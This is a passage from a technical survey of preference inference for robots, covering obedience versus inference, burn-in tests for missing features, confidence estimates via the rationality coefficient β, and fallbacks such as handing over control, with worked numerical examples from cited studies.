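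Some later work favours robots that do more than interpret behaviour literally. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested artificial teachers and learners that moved three blocks into any of 35 arrangements. Pedagogic teachers, whose demonstrations were designed to be clear, and ordinary teachers were each paired with literal learners and with "pragmatic" learners, which go beyond literal interpretation. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner identified the ordinary teacher's goal 61% of the time, while the literal learner identified the pedagogic teacher's goal 50% of the time. This is the opposite of what Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts for these two mismatched pairs. With 500 or 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the literal learner with the pedagogic teacher did slightly better.

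The theorem doesn't apply here because the pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it. During training, it receives an extra reward whenever it can recognise its own goal from its own movements, which also makes it better at recognising the teacher's goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues show that a robot can get better at resolving ambiguity without relying on the assumption that failed in the human data, though they didn't test this with human teachers.

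### Where obedience fits in

Milli and Dragan compare two ways of inferring preferences, and neither robot just does as it is told, so their result isn't direct evidence for literal compliance. In the grass example, a robot that copied the person's choice of surface would cross the grass only if she had, so it would earn the same as the pedagogic robot, 1.50 units with a pedagogic person and 0.75 with a literal one. The literal robot earns more than this copying robot when the person is just walking and less when she is teaching.

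Replacing R₀ with an obedient robot is also not enough to extend the proof to obedience, because the third step would then require obedience to be the best response to the way the person ordinarily gives orders. Over a long order-giving game with a correct model, obedience is the best response only if the person never makes a mistake.

The result gives the case for obedience some indirect support. The robot that assumed less about the person's motives lost less when it was wrong, much as a wrong β doesn't harm the maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores its prior. An obedient robot doesn't infer a person's motives, so it can't mistake an ordinary action for a lesson, but it can carry out a lesson as if it were an order. If the woman with the coffee tells the robot to follow her exaggerated path, it will go a metre out of its way on every trip.

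An obedient robot also has no use for information that isn't an order. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a listener to take a particular action, from descriptions, which tell a listener what makes actions good or bad. In its mushroom-picking example, a robot can obey an instruction to pick a certain mushroom, but it has to draw an inference from a description before acting. The paper concludes from its models and an online experiment that descriptions and pragmatic inference are both powerful ways for a machine to learn what people value.

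Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people teach than to build robots that expect people to teach, and that simpler robots may be easier to teach. This is perhaps the strongest point for obedience here, since a person who knows that a robot will do exactly as she says can choose her orders accordingly. Their experiment couldn't test this because its participants taught another person and never saw how a robot responded.

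## Detecting missing features from orders the robot cannot explain

A robot that lacks a feature may still be able to tell that something is wrong, because the features it has will not explain some of the person's orders. In Milli and colleagues' test for this, the robot obeys for the first few rounds and checks whether its features could explain each order. If they explain nearly all of them, it starts acting on inferred preferences, and otherwise it keeps obeying.

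### Why the first order is special

The test relies on a theorem about the first order a person gives. At that point the maximum-likelihood robot has no prior and no other evidence about her, so it gives her the benefit of the doubt. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the cap on the length of the weights is large enough, the robot follows the first order if and only if the order is undominated, meaning that some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one.

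The robot never follows a dominated order, so the proof only has to deal with undominated ones:

1. Take weights θ* that make the order the single best action. Multiplying them by a positive number *c* leaves it the best.
2. As *c* grows, the probability that a noisily rational person gives this order rises towards 1 but never gets there, which is why the robot needs the cap.
3. At some *c* the probability passes one half. If the cap allows weights that long, the robot's estimate must make the order at least as probable as they do.
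4. No other action can then be as probable. In this model the most probable order is also the action with the highest reward, so the robot follows it.

The required cap depends on the options. Suppose three options have features (2, 0), (−3, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the person orders the third. With β = 0.5 and a cap below about 1, the weights that best explain her order give the first option the highest score, so the robot refuses. With a higher cap, it obeys.

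The maximum-likelihood robot is therefore at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. If any of those robots follows the order, the order is undominated, so the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too.

The posterior-mean robot offers no such guarantee, because its prior can outweigh a single order. The robot that was 80% sure an action was good, for example, performed it despite a first order to do nothing, even though one of the two weights it considered made doing nothing best. A third kind of robot, which acts on the single most probable weights after taking the prior into account, can refuse a first order that even the posterior-mean robot follows. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, β is 0.5, and the person orders the robot to do nothing. The probabilities become about 0.65 and 0.35, so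 the action is worth −0.4 on average and the posterior-mean robot obeys. The third robot looks only at the likelier value, +1, and acts. (Milli and colleagues leave out their own counterexamples to save space.)

### The test

The robot obeys for a burn-in period of *B* rounds. It treats each order in that period as if it were the first it had ever heard, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have followed it. The share of orders that pass decides what it does from then on:

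```
passed = 0
for n = 1 to B:
    w = weights within the cap that best explain order[n] alone
    if order[n] is the best action under w:
        passed = passed + 1
    do order[n]

for n = B+1, B+2, ...:
    if passed / B < 1 - epsilon:
        do order[n]
    else:
        w = weights within the cap that best explain order[1..n]
        do the best action under w
```

The paper's formula doesn't cover a share of exactly 1 − ε, which can easily happen (for example, nine orders out of ten when ε = 0.1). The version above counts it as a pass.

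Milli and colleagues write that the share should be close to one if "undominated orders are expected to be rare". They must mean *dominated* orders, since the undominated ones are those the robot follows. The published version has the same phrase.

Suppose a delivery robot considers only time when choosing among three routes, which save 0, 1 and 3 minutes. A person orders it to take the route that saves 1 minute because that route stays furthest from her. No weight on time would make that route the only best choice, so the robot cannot explain the order. If she keeps giving orders like this, the robot keeps obeying and she gets the route she wants.

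In the simulation, Milli and colleagues used the first ten orders as the burn-in. The robot with the test had a higher autonomy advantage than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The paper doesn't give the value of ε.

The second result provides little evidence about false alarms, because none could occur. With ten actions and at least nine features, every order is undominated and so passes the check.

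### What the test can't detect

For the same reason, the test can fail to detect a missing feature, a problem Milli and colleagues don't discuss. If the robot knows nine of the ten features that matter to the person, it passes the test whatever she orders, even if she chooses her orders at random. Ten points with independent, normally distributed features span nine dimensions with probability one, which makes every point a corner of their convex hull.

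With fewer known features, the test's power depends on how many options are corners. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) gives an exact formula for the average number of corners when the features are normally distributed, as they are in the simulations. The second and third columns below apply it to ten options. The third assumes that the person picks her orders at random and that a single failure is enough to keep the robot obedient. The last column uses the earlier rough calculation for a robot that has learned the weights of its known features perfectly.

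| Known features, out of ten | Average number of corners | Chance that ten random orders all pass | Long-run advantage over obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | almost 0 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.2% | −1.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 14% | −0.8 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 61% | −0.4 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 91% | about 0 |
| 6 | 9.99 | 99% | +0.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | +1.2 |

Real orders should pass somewhat more often than random ones, because the person's preferences about the features the robot does know make her more likely to choose orders at the corners.

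The test's misses do little harm in these simulations. It usually detects a robot that models three features or fewer, which would do much better by obeying. It rarely detects one that models five or more, but that robot does at least as well as it would by obeying. The worst case is a robot that models four features, which usually passes the test and then does about 0.4 units a round worse than it would by obeying.

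But this depends on the simulated features being about equally important. If nine weights are of ordinary size, the tenth is 30, and the robot lacks the tenth feature, it still passes every time. Once it starts to infer, it ignores nearly everything the person cares about, and by a rough calculation it loses about 40 units a round compared with obeying.

Extra features make the test even worse at detecting missing ones. A robot with nine features, none of which matters to the person, passes the test as reliably as a robot with all the right features. Its choices are worth nothing to her on average, while her own orders are worth about 3.3 units a round. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of too many features. Extra features protect the robot only if they include the relevant ones, and they also disable the test that might have revealed that those were missing.

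The number of options matters as much as the number of features. When a person chooses between two options, both are corners unless the robot sees them as identical, so the test almost never detects a problem. The delivery robot that knew about time but not distance had two options in every round, so it would have passed a burn-in of any length and then refused the fast route that stayed clear of her. The impatient person who kept ordering whatever came soonest would also pass, since she also had two options each time.

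More options make the test stronger. With two known features and a hundred normally distributed options, there are about nine corners on average, according to a formula in *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (2024). An order unrelated to those two features would therefore fail the test about 91% of the time.

The test falls short partly because it checks each order separately. If a person orders one action today and its opposite tomorrow, both orders pass as long as both actions are corners, even though no single set of weights makes both orders best. To notice the conflict, the robot would have to measure how well one explanation fits all her orders together.

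### False alarms

An order can also fail the test because the person made a mistake. Suppose the three routes again save 0, 1 and 3 minutes, but she cares only about time and values each minute at one unit, so the robot's only feature is the right one. With β = 0.5, she orders the middle route by mistake about 23% of the time, and each of those orders fails the test.

With ten burn-in orders and ε = 0.1, at most one order may fail, so the robot has about a 71% chance of deciding that its features are wrong and obeying from then on. Her orders are worth about 2.1 units a round on average and the fastest route is worth 3, so after a false alarm she loses about 0.9 units in every later round.

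Extending the burn-in makes this worse. The share of orders that pass settles at about 77%, so with a long enough burn-in the robot is almost certain to raise a false alarm. It would need an ε above 0.23 to avoid one, but the designer can't work out that figure without knowing how erratic the person is. The robot can't tell from single orders whether somebody takes the middle route by mistake or for a reason the robot can't represent.

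With a larger ε, more faulty robots pass the burn-in. A robot that knows three of the ten features passes ten rounds of random orders 14% of the time if no failures are allowed, and about 44% of the time if the designer tolerates one. For a given ε, some missing features will go undetected however long the burn-in lasts. A robot that knows four features fails to explain at most about 5% of orders. If ε is 0.1, it passes about 92% of the time after ten random orders and about 99% after a hundred, because a longer burn-in measures its failure rate more accurately and that rate is below ε.

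A long burn-in otherwise has fairly little downside. In this game, a person's orders don't depend on what the robot does with them, so an obedient robot learns as much from each order as one that acts on its estimate. It only misses the advantage of acting on its estimate during those rounds, which is small at first because it hasn't yet learned much.

Permanent obedience does more harm, especially with erratic people. In the simulated game, a person with a β of 0.5 loses about 1.4 units a round through her own mistakes, and one with a β of 0.1 loses almost four. A robot with the right model would eventually recover nearly all of that. When dominated orders are possible, a more erratic person gives more of them, so she is also more likely to end up with a robot that obeys forever.

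After a failure, the robot could keep counting and reconsider later. This would help if the first ten orders were unlucky, but not if her mistakes keep the long-run share below the limit. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that finds its features inadequate instead tries to learn a new one.

### Mixing in some obedience

Milli and colleagues also describe a gentler way to make a robot more obedient. In round *n* it obeys with probability $c_n$ and otherwise acts on its estimate, and $c_n$ falls towards zero over time. Since it gains nothing over obedience in the rounds when it obeys, its advantage is

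$$\Delta_n = (1-c_n)\,\Delta_n^{\text{infer}}$$

where $\Delta_n^{\text{infer}}$ is the advantage it would have by always acting on its estimate. As $c_n$ approaches zero, the two become equal, so a robot with the right model still reaches the largest possible advantage. With $c_n = 1/n$, for example, it certainly obeys the first order, obeys the tenth for this reason one time in ten, and does so only about five times in the first hundred rounds. The burn-in without the test is a special case, in which $c_n$ is 1 for the first *B* rounds and 0 afterwards.

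Mixing obedience with inference protects the person while the robot has too little data for a good estimate. It doesn't protect her from a missing feature, because that harm continues after the obedience has faded. A robot that knows three of the ten features and would lose 0.8 units a round by inferring still loses about 0.79 in the hundredth round. The robot also decides at random when to obey, so it is no more likely to obey an order that its features can't explain than one that they can.

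The test does respond to such orders, but a robot that fails it keeps $c_n$ at 1 forever. The robot is guaranteed to eventually reach the largest advantage only if $c_n$ falls to zero, so the guarantee no longer applies after a false alarm.

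## Measuring how well any known objective explains the person

The burn-in test misses conflicts between a person's orders. A robot can detect them if it estimates the rationality coefficient β along with the person's preferences, instead of assuming a value for β.

Suppose again that the one feature is +1 for action A and −1 for action B, and that its weight is either +1 or −1. The person is choosing by something the robot can't represent. She orders each action five times, then orders A once more. If the robot assumes a β of 1, the first ten orders cancel out and the eleventh makes it 88% sure that she prefers A.

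Suppose the robot also considers a β of 0, which means that her orders have nothing to do with the feature, and initially treats the two values as equally likely. After ten evenly split orders, it rates a β of 0 about 77 times as probable as a β of 1, because someone with a real preference would rarely split her orders evenly. The eleventh order then raises its probability that she prefers A to only 50.5%.

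With β fixed, the robot can only judge which preference fits better, and more data can make its mistake worse. If she orders A 55 times out of 100, the robot puts the odds that she prefers A at about 485 million to 1. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that when the model is wrong, the ordinary Bayesian posterior ends up concentrated on a single "least bad" answer. If the robot can also vary β, its best explanation of the same hundred orders is a preference for A with a β of only 0.1, so it can see how little that preference explains her choices.

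Bobu and colleagues call this use of β "situational confidence". If β is low under every objective the robot knows, the person may want something that none of those objectives can express.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

A robot can infer only the product of β and the weights from a person's orders, so an estimate of β means nothing if the weights can have any length. For example, weights of 3 and 4 with a β of 1 fit exactly as well as weights of 0.6 and 0.8 with a β of 5. Bobu and colleagues rule out such rescaling by considering only weights of length 1. The direction of the weights then represents what the person wants, and β represents how closely her behaviour follows it.

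β still depends on the units. If distance is the only feature and the designer measures it in centimetres instead of metres, the same behaviour gives a β one hundredth as large. So no single threshold for a "low" β can suit every task. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task with a few simulated examples from it.

Fixing the length at 1 also means the weights can't all be zero. A person who cares about none of the known features therefore gets a β near zero, just like a person who cares strongly about a missing one.

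### Predicting where a person will walk

The idea came from research on how robots can avoid people. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) study a small quadcopter that has to cross a room while a person walks around in it. The person walks at about 1 metre a second and the quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25, so the quadcopter needs to predict where she is going to avoid her.

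The robot assumes that she is taking the shortest route to a known goal *g*. From position *x*, it values a step *u* at

$$Q(x,u) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that remains after it. The noisily rational formula then turns these values into probabilities.

Suppose she is five metres from the goal and can step one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. A step towards the goal is worth −5, a step to either side about −6.1 and a step back −7. With a β of 10, the chance that she steps left is about 1 in 59,000, while with a β of 0.05 it is about 1 in 4. If the robot initially considers these two values equally likely, one step to the left makes the lower β almost 15,000 times as probable as the higher one. A step towards the goal makes the higher β only 3.8 times as probable as the lower one, so it takes eight such steps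 to outweigh one step to the left.

Confidence can therefore collapse in a single step but takes much longer to recover. Fisac and colleagues let the robot's beliefs about β drift back towards equal probability for every value between observations, so old surprises gradually lose their influence. They found that about ten possible values of β were enough.

The robot averages over its beliefs about β to predict where she will be. The prediction is a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high, and it spreads out in all directions when β is low. The planner rejects any point on the quadcopter's path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%. The planner checks each moment separately, which underestimates the risk of the whole path, and relies on frequent replanning to make up for this.

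To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that estimated β with one that fixed it at 10 and another that fixed it at 0.05. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the robot knew.

In the second set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two came closer. It also reached its destination sooner than either of them.

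In the third, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which wasn't on the robot's list of goals. This robot had to infer the person's goal as well as β. All three robots kept a similar distance from the person, but the one that estimated β finished several seconds sooner.

A robot with a fixed low β came closer to people avoiding the spill, probably because a low β makes the robot predict that the person will wander at random. Someone who wanders at random doesn't get very far, so the robot may have underestimated how far a purposeful walker would go.

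Fisac and colleagues tested only two fixed values of β, both extreme, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from adjusting β and how much from avoiding a bad fixed value. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the quadcopter, though the researchers flew a real one around a person as a demonstration.

Many newer systems predict people's movements with neural networks, which may not have an explicit reward function for β to multiply. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies β to the spread of the forecast instead. The paper's network predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves, and the method divides the variance of each curve by β. A β of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged. The paper's lowest value, 0.03, makes each curve almost six times as wide.

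They tested this in two simulated cases based on recorded traffic. In the first, a self-driving car approaches a junction at 21 metres a second while another car starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. The network predicts that the other car will stay still or move slowly. If the self-driving car relies on this forecast, it doesn't detect the danger until it is 10.5 metres from the stop line. It needs 22 metres to stop even at full braking, so it crashes. With the wider forecast, it detects the danger 52 metres from the line and stops safely.

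In the second case, another driver runs a stop sign. The car that estimates β detects the danger 48 metres from the line and stops in time, while the car that relies on the network detects it at 6 metres and crashes. Nakamura and Bansal chose both cases because the network was likely to predict them badly, and they tuned the lowest β by hand for these two cases. The results show that the method can prevent a crash, but they don't measure how often it would do so or how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

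*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the original method much faster. According to the paper, earlier demonstrations needed slow robots and involved at most two people, because the robot had to work through every position a person might reach. Lu and colleagues instead simulate many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, drawing a goal and a β for each from the robot's current beliefs. This produces 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and they used it to steer a real robot among several people. The robot still chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it still depends on a low β to detect that someone is heading elsewhere.

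### Learning from demonstrations

The quadcopter only has to keep out of the person's way. Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot arm that adopts the objective it infers, so a wrong inference changes what the robot itself tries to do.

In their first method, a person takes hold of the arm and guides it through the whole task. For each combination of weights θ and β, the robot calculates how probable her trajectory *x* was and updates its beliefs *b*:

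$$P(x \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}}, \qquad b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

Here Φ(x) is the total of each feature along the trajectory. The signs are negative because the weights represent costs instead of rewards. Since the robot can't add up every possible trajectory, the sum covers 1,500 that the researchers generated by optimising for randomly chosen weights. The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and all 171 combinations start out equally likely.

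If β is zero, every trajectory is equally probable whatever the weights, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the weights. This means the robot learns less from demonstrations it explains poorly. If the most probable β is below some threshold under every set of weights, the robot can also raise an alarm and, for example, ask the person for help.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model always included the same three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The researchers varied what they asked people to demonstrate.

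In the task of keeping the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. One good demonstration gave a β of 100. With all 12, the most probable β was only about 1, because two people had passed too close to the laptop and one β had to fit all the demonstrations. Even so, the robot was more confident in the weights than after the one good demonstration.

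The researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for this. It assigned about the same probability to every set of weights and the highest probability to the lowest values of β, as the researchers had hoped.

But the method partly failed when people were given the same instruction and started in a different position. Some people's movements kept the cup well away from both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, its confidence was still low, though it slightly favored the laptop explanation.

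The delivery robot whose model included time but not distance had the same problem. A known feature that is correlated with the missing one can explain the person's behaviour well, and situational confidence measures only how good the explanation is. Over many rounds, that robot would infer that the person disliked saving time, with a β of about 0.74. With both features, it would infer the right weights and a β of about 3.2. The wrong explanation gives a lower β, but not one near zero, so the designer could easily set the threshold too low to catch it. More demonstrations help only if some break the correlation, as those from the people who ignored the laptop did.

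In the last version, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The robot measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best trajectory dropped straight down and then ran just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot couldn't clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration. It did identify them from all 12, with a reasonably high β.

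Bobu and colleagues attribute this to people finding it hard to give a good demonstration. People may also have meant something slightly different by "close to the table", in which case the robot was right to doubt its feature.

### Learning from pushes

Comparing every combination of weights and β is too slow when a person pushes a moving arm and expects it to respond immediately. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without using the weights. They assume the person first decides what the arm's features should be, then chooses a push that achieves this with little effort.

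Let *u* be her push, expressed as the forces it puts on the arm's joints, with ‖u‖² as her effort. The derivation has three steps:

1. Compare her push only with pushes that would have changed the known features in the same way. Their feature costs are all equal, so the weights cancel out and only effort matters. The probability of her push is proportional to e^(−βλ‖u‖²), where λ is how much she minds effort.
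2. Find the smallest of these pushes, *u\**, and approximate the total over all of them with a bell curve around it. If a push has *k* dimensions, the log-probability of hers is then, apart from a constant,

$$\ln P(u) = -\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right) + \frac{k}{2}\ln\beta$$

3. Set the slope with respect to β to zero, which gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

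The estimate β̂ is high if she used little more effort than she needed. Suppose *k* is 3 and λ is 1. She pushes the arm sideways, away from herself, with an effort of 25, and the cup happens to drop slightly. A push straight down with an effort of 1 would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is 3/(2 × 24), or about 0.06. If she had pushed almost straight down, with an effort of 1.5 where 1 was enough, β̂ would have been 3/(2 × 0.5), or 3.

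This measurement lets the robot avoid the mistake with the woman who pushed the cup away from herself. If she had wanted the cup nearer the table, she could have lowered it with much less effort, so she probably wanted something else.

The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, which makes a gentle push look better explained than a hard one in the same direction. If the sideways push and its effect on the cup's height were both a tenth as large, the two efforts would be 0.25 and 0.01, and the estimate would be 6.25, higher than for the well-aimed push. This weakness should do little harm, because the robot learns less from a push that hardly changes the features.

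The robot next converts β̂ into a probability *q* that the features it knows can explain the push. To make this possible, the researchers collect pushes whose purpose they know and record how β̂ is distributed for explained and unexplained ones. The robot then updates its weights by

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,q\,\left(\Phi_D - \Phi_R\right)$$

where Φ_R and Φ_D are the features of the path before and after the push, and α controls the speed of learning. (The probability *q* also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both numerically.)

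Earlier methods in effect set *q* to 1 for every push. If a push reduces the cup's total distance from the table by 2 and α is 0.1, the penalty for being far from the table rises by 0.2 when *q* is 1, but by only 0.01 when *q* is 0.05.

Bobu and colleagues left λ out of the formula in 2018, but this doesn't matter because, after calibrating with known pushes, multiplying every β̂ by the same number makes no difference. The setting that controls how much the robot expects the features to vary when it can't explain a push does matter. If it is far too high or far too low, the robot learns from every push as though it could explain it. The researchers had no automatic way to choose this setting.

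Their 2018 and 2020 papers report the same two experiments with pushes. In the first, 12 people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup, pushing it once each time it did the task. They tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. The arm didn't learn during the experiment, so the researchers could later calculate what β̂ would have been if the arm had known different features.

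On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was trying to change (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The estimates were close to zero when the robot didn't know the feature and varied widely when it did, because some people pushed more accurately than others. This difference in averages doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

The second experiment tested whether this improved learning. Another 12 people, none of whom had used the robot before, corrected it while it did four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone used both a robot that estimated β and one that learned from every push in full, and no one was told how either worked.

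The researchers measured regret as the difference in features between the path the person was supposed to teach and the path the robot took. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its regret was significantly lower if it estimated β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, estimating β made no significant difference (p = 0.9991), though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small one.

The participants' survey answers fit this pattern. They reported significantly less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The robot still lacked the feature it needed to learn what they wanted.

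Newer work looks for less ambiguous evidence than a single push. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that earlier methods focus on what to learn from a correction after it happens and neglect when and why the person decided to intervene. It uses the timing of corrections as further evidence of the person's goal.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that a single push changes many features. It describes an earlier remedy by Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues, in which the robot updates only the feature that changed most. This reduced unintended learning, but it wouldn't have helped the woman with the cup, because the robot knew only one feature and would still have updated it. In the new approach, the person moves an object instead of pushing the robot. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object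 can explain the change in the features.

### What the size of β doesn't reveal

A robot can't tell from a low β which of its assumptions is wrong. The person may care about a feature missing from the robot's model, but she may also be careless, misjudge where her actions will lead, or make mistakes that the noisily rational formula doesn't describe. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong set of features from a wrong model of how people choose.

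Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how she pursues it, and estimating β doesn't avoid this problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from their proof that a method has to either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data. A robot that estimates β mostly assumes a model, because it takes people to be noisily rational and estimates only how noisy they are.

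A high β doesn't guarantee that the model is right, either. The impatient person who wanted B but ordered A nine times out of eleven looks like someone with a fairly consistent preference for A, so the robot would have no reason to doubt its model.

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation may be that a robot with a rich set of possible objectives can nearly always find one that fits. It then mistakes a missing feature for a little noise. The burn-in test has the same problem when the robot has many features. But a robot that estimates β can improve with more data, because it needs one objective to fit everything the person has done. A wrong objective is harder to fit to all of her behaviour when that behaviour is more varied.

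*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* also finds misspecification harder to detect when a model has many parameters to estimate. Its test compares the ordinary posterior with an alternative designed to make good predictions. The two make predictions with a similar spread if the model is right, but the alternative's predictions are much more spread out if the model is wrong, and more data doesn't remove that uncertainty. The paper applies the test to simple simulations and to seismic tomography, which uses earthquake waves to map the inside of the Earth, so the test's value for robots is still unknown.

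Other recent work tries to identify which feature the robot has poor evidence about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where each feature *i* has its own β, the probability of a trajectory *τ* is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Fixing the length of the weights no longer gives β a clear meaning, because the demonstrations reveal only the product of β and θ for each feature. If that product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature, or she may care but have neglected it while concentrating on something else.

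The robot decides which features to ask about by comparing how much each one varied with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations by people who did or didn't pay attention to it. A language model helps the robot judge which features are likely to matter.

In simulations, the robot began with ten demonstrations and asked for up to five more. It generally learned the true reward better than a robot that asked about features at random. The researchers also tested the questions on 12 people, using a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised its score by an average of 0.021, where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Its score fell by 0.018 when it asked for demonstrations without naming a feature, and by 0.016 when it only showed people what it had learned so far.

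The robot in that study always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The study therefore shows that asking about the right feature helps, but only the simulations tested whether the robot could find that feature. In the simulations, the robot looked for a neglected feature among those it already knew, and it could not estimate β for a feature missing from its model.

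## What the robot does when its confidence is low

A low β under every objective the robot knows means that none of them explains the person well, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do next. Bobu and colleagues propose different responses for different settings, and later work on robots that people steer themselves adds another. When the woman pushes the cup away from herself and the arm can't explain her push, it has four possible fallbacks:

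| Fallback | What the arm does after her push | When it is the safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over control | moves only as she moves it | she can see any danger and do the task herself |
| Discard the input | goes back to its old path | the push was probably an accident and the old path is safe |
| Act more cautiously | carries on, but slower and with wider margins | it can't stop and nobody is able to steer it |
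| Stop and ask | holds still until she explains | waiting does no harm and she can answer |

Only the robot that hands over control carries out her push literally. If the arm discards the push, it returns to a path that passes close to her, and she has to push it away again. Bobu and colleagues suggest discarding the push as a fallback for a robot that works near a person and receives occasional corrections. In the correction experiment, their own arm came close to discarding pushes that didn't fit its model. Those pushes hardly changed its plan, so it went on making the mistake people were trying to correct.

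The robot can't choose between these fallbacks from β alone, because an accidental bump and a deliberate push for a reason it can't represent can give the same β. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that following a deliberate push is worth 3 units to the woman, while following an accidental one spills the coffee and costs her 6. Going back to the old path is worth 0. A question costs her half a unit of her time and always gets the right answer. If *p* is the probability that she meant to push the arm, the expected values are

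$$\text{follow: } 3p - 6(1-p), \qquad \text{ask: } 3p - 0.5, \qquad \text{discard: } 0$$

The robot should discard the push if *p* is below 1/6, follow it if *p* is above 11/12, and ask in between. If asking lost more than 2 units, the robot should never ask, and should follow the push whenever *p* is above 2/3. The robot has to estimate *p* from something other than β, such as whether she keeps pushing.

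The drawbacks of each response also depend on the setting. Bobu and colleagues recommend that a robot stop and ask when it is doing a task with a person, such as moving an object. In fast traffic, stopping to ask could cause a crash, and so could handing control to a driver who isn't watching the road.

### Acting more cautiously

Caution is the natural choice for the quadcopter that avoided pedestrians. Someone walking across the room hasn't given it an order to obey, so when β is low it keeps further away from her.

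A robot arm uses its estimate of the person's objective to decide what to do, not what to avoid, so a low β doesn't make it cautious in the same way. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the arm choose the plan with the lowest expected cost under its current beliefs about the weights in her objective. But if β is zero, her input doesn't change those beliefs, so the arm in effect discards it and follows the plan it would have chosen anyway.

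They also suggest multiplying the cost under each objective by its β, so that the objectives the robot is surest about count for more. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to want the cup kept away from the laptop, with a β of 4, or near the table, with a β of 0.5. A low path past the laptop costs 3 under the laptop objective and 0 under the table objective, while a high path costs 0 and 5. Without the weighting, the average cost is 1.5 for the low path and 2.5 for the high path, so the robot takes the low one. With the weighting, the averages become 6 and 1.25, so it takes the high one. If β were equally low under both objectives, though, the weighting would multiply both averages by the same number and the robot would still take the low path.

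An arm that can't explain the person's behavior therefore needs a separate rule for caution, such as moving at half speed. Slowing down gives her more time to react even if the robot can't identify what worries her. Wider margins help only around things the robot tracks. The arm with the cup could have stayed further from the table but not from people, because it didn't measure its distance from them.

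In principle, a robot could treat both the weights and β as unknown and plan ahead under that uncertainty. Bobu and colleagues note that this takes too much computation for large, real-world problems. The robot would also still consider only the objectives it can represent.

### Handing over control

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that gives control back to the person when it can't explain what she is doing. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or keyboard while the robot guesses what she is trying to do and helps. The help is useful because an arm with seven joints is hard to steer by hand. But if she wants to do something that isn't on the robot's list of known intents, the robot helps with the wrong task and she has to fight it.

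At each moment the robot blends her command with its own:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{person}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

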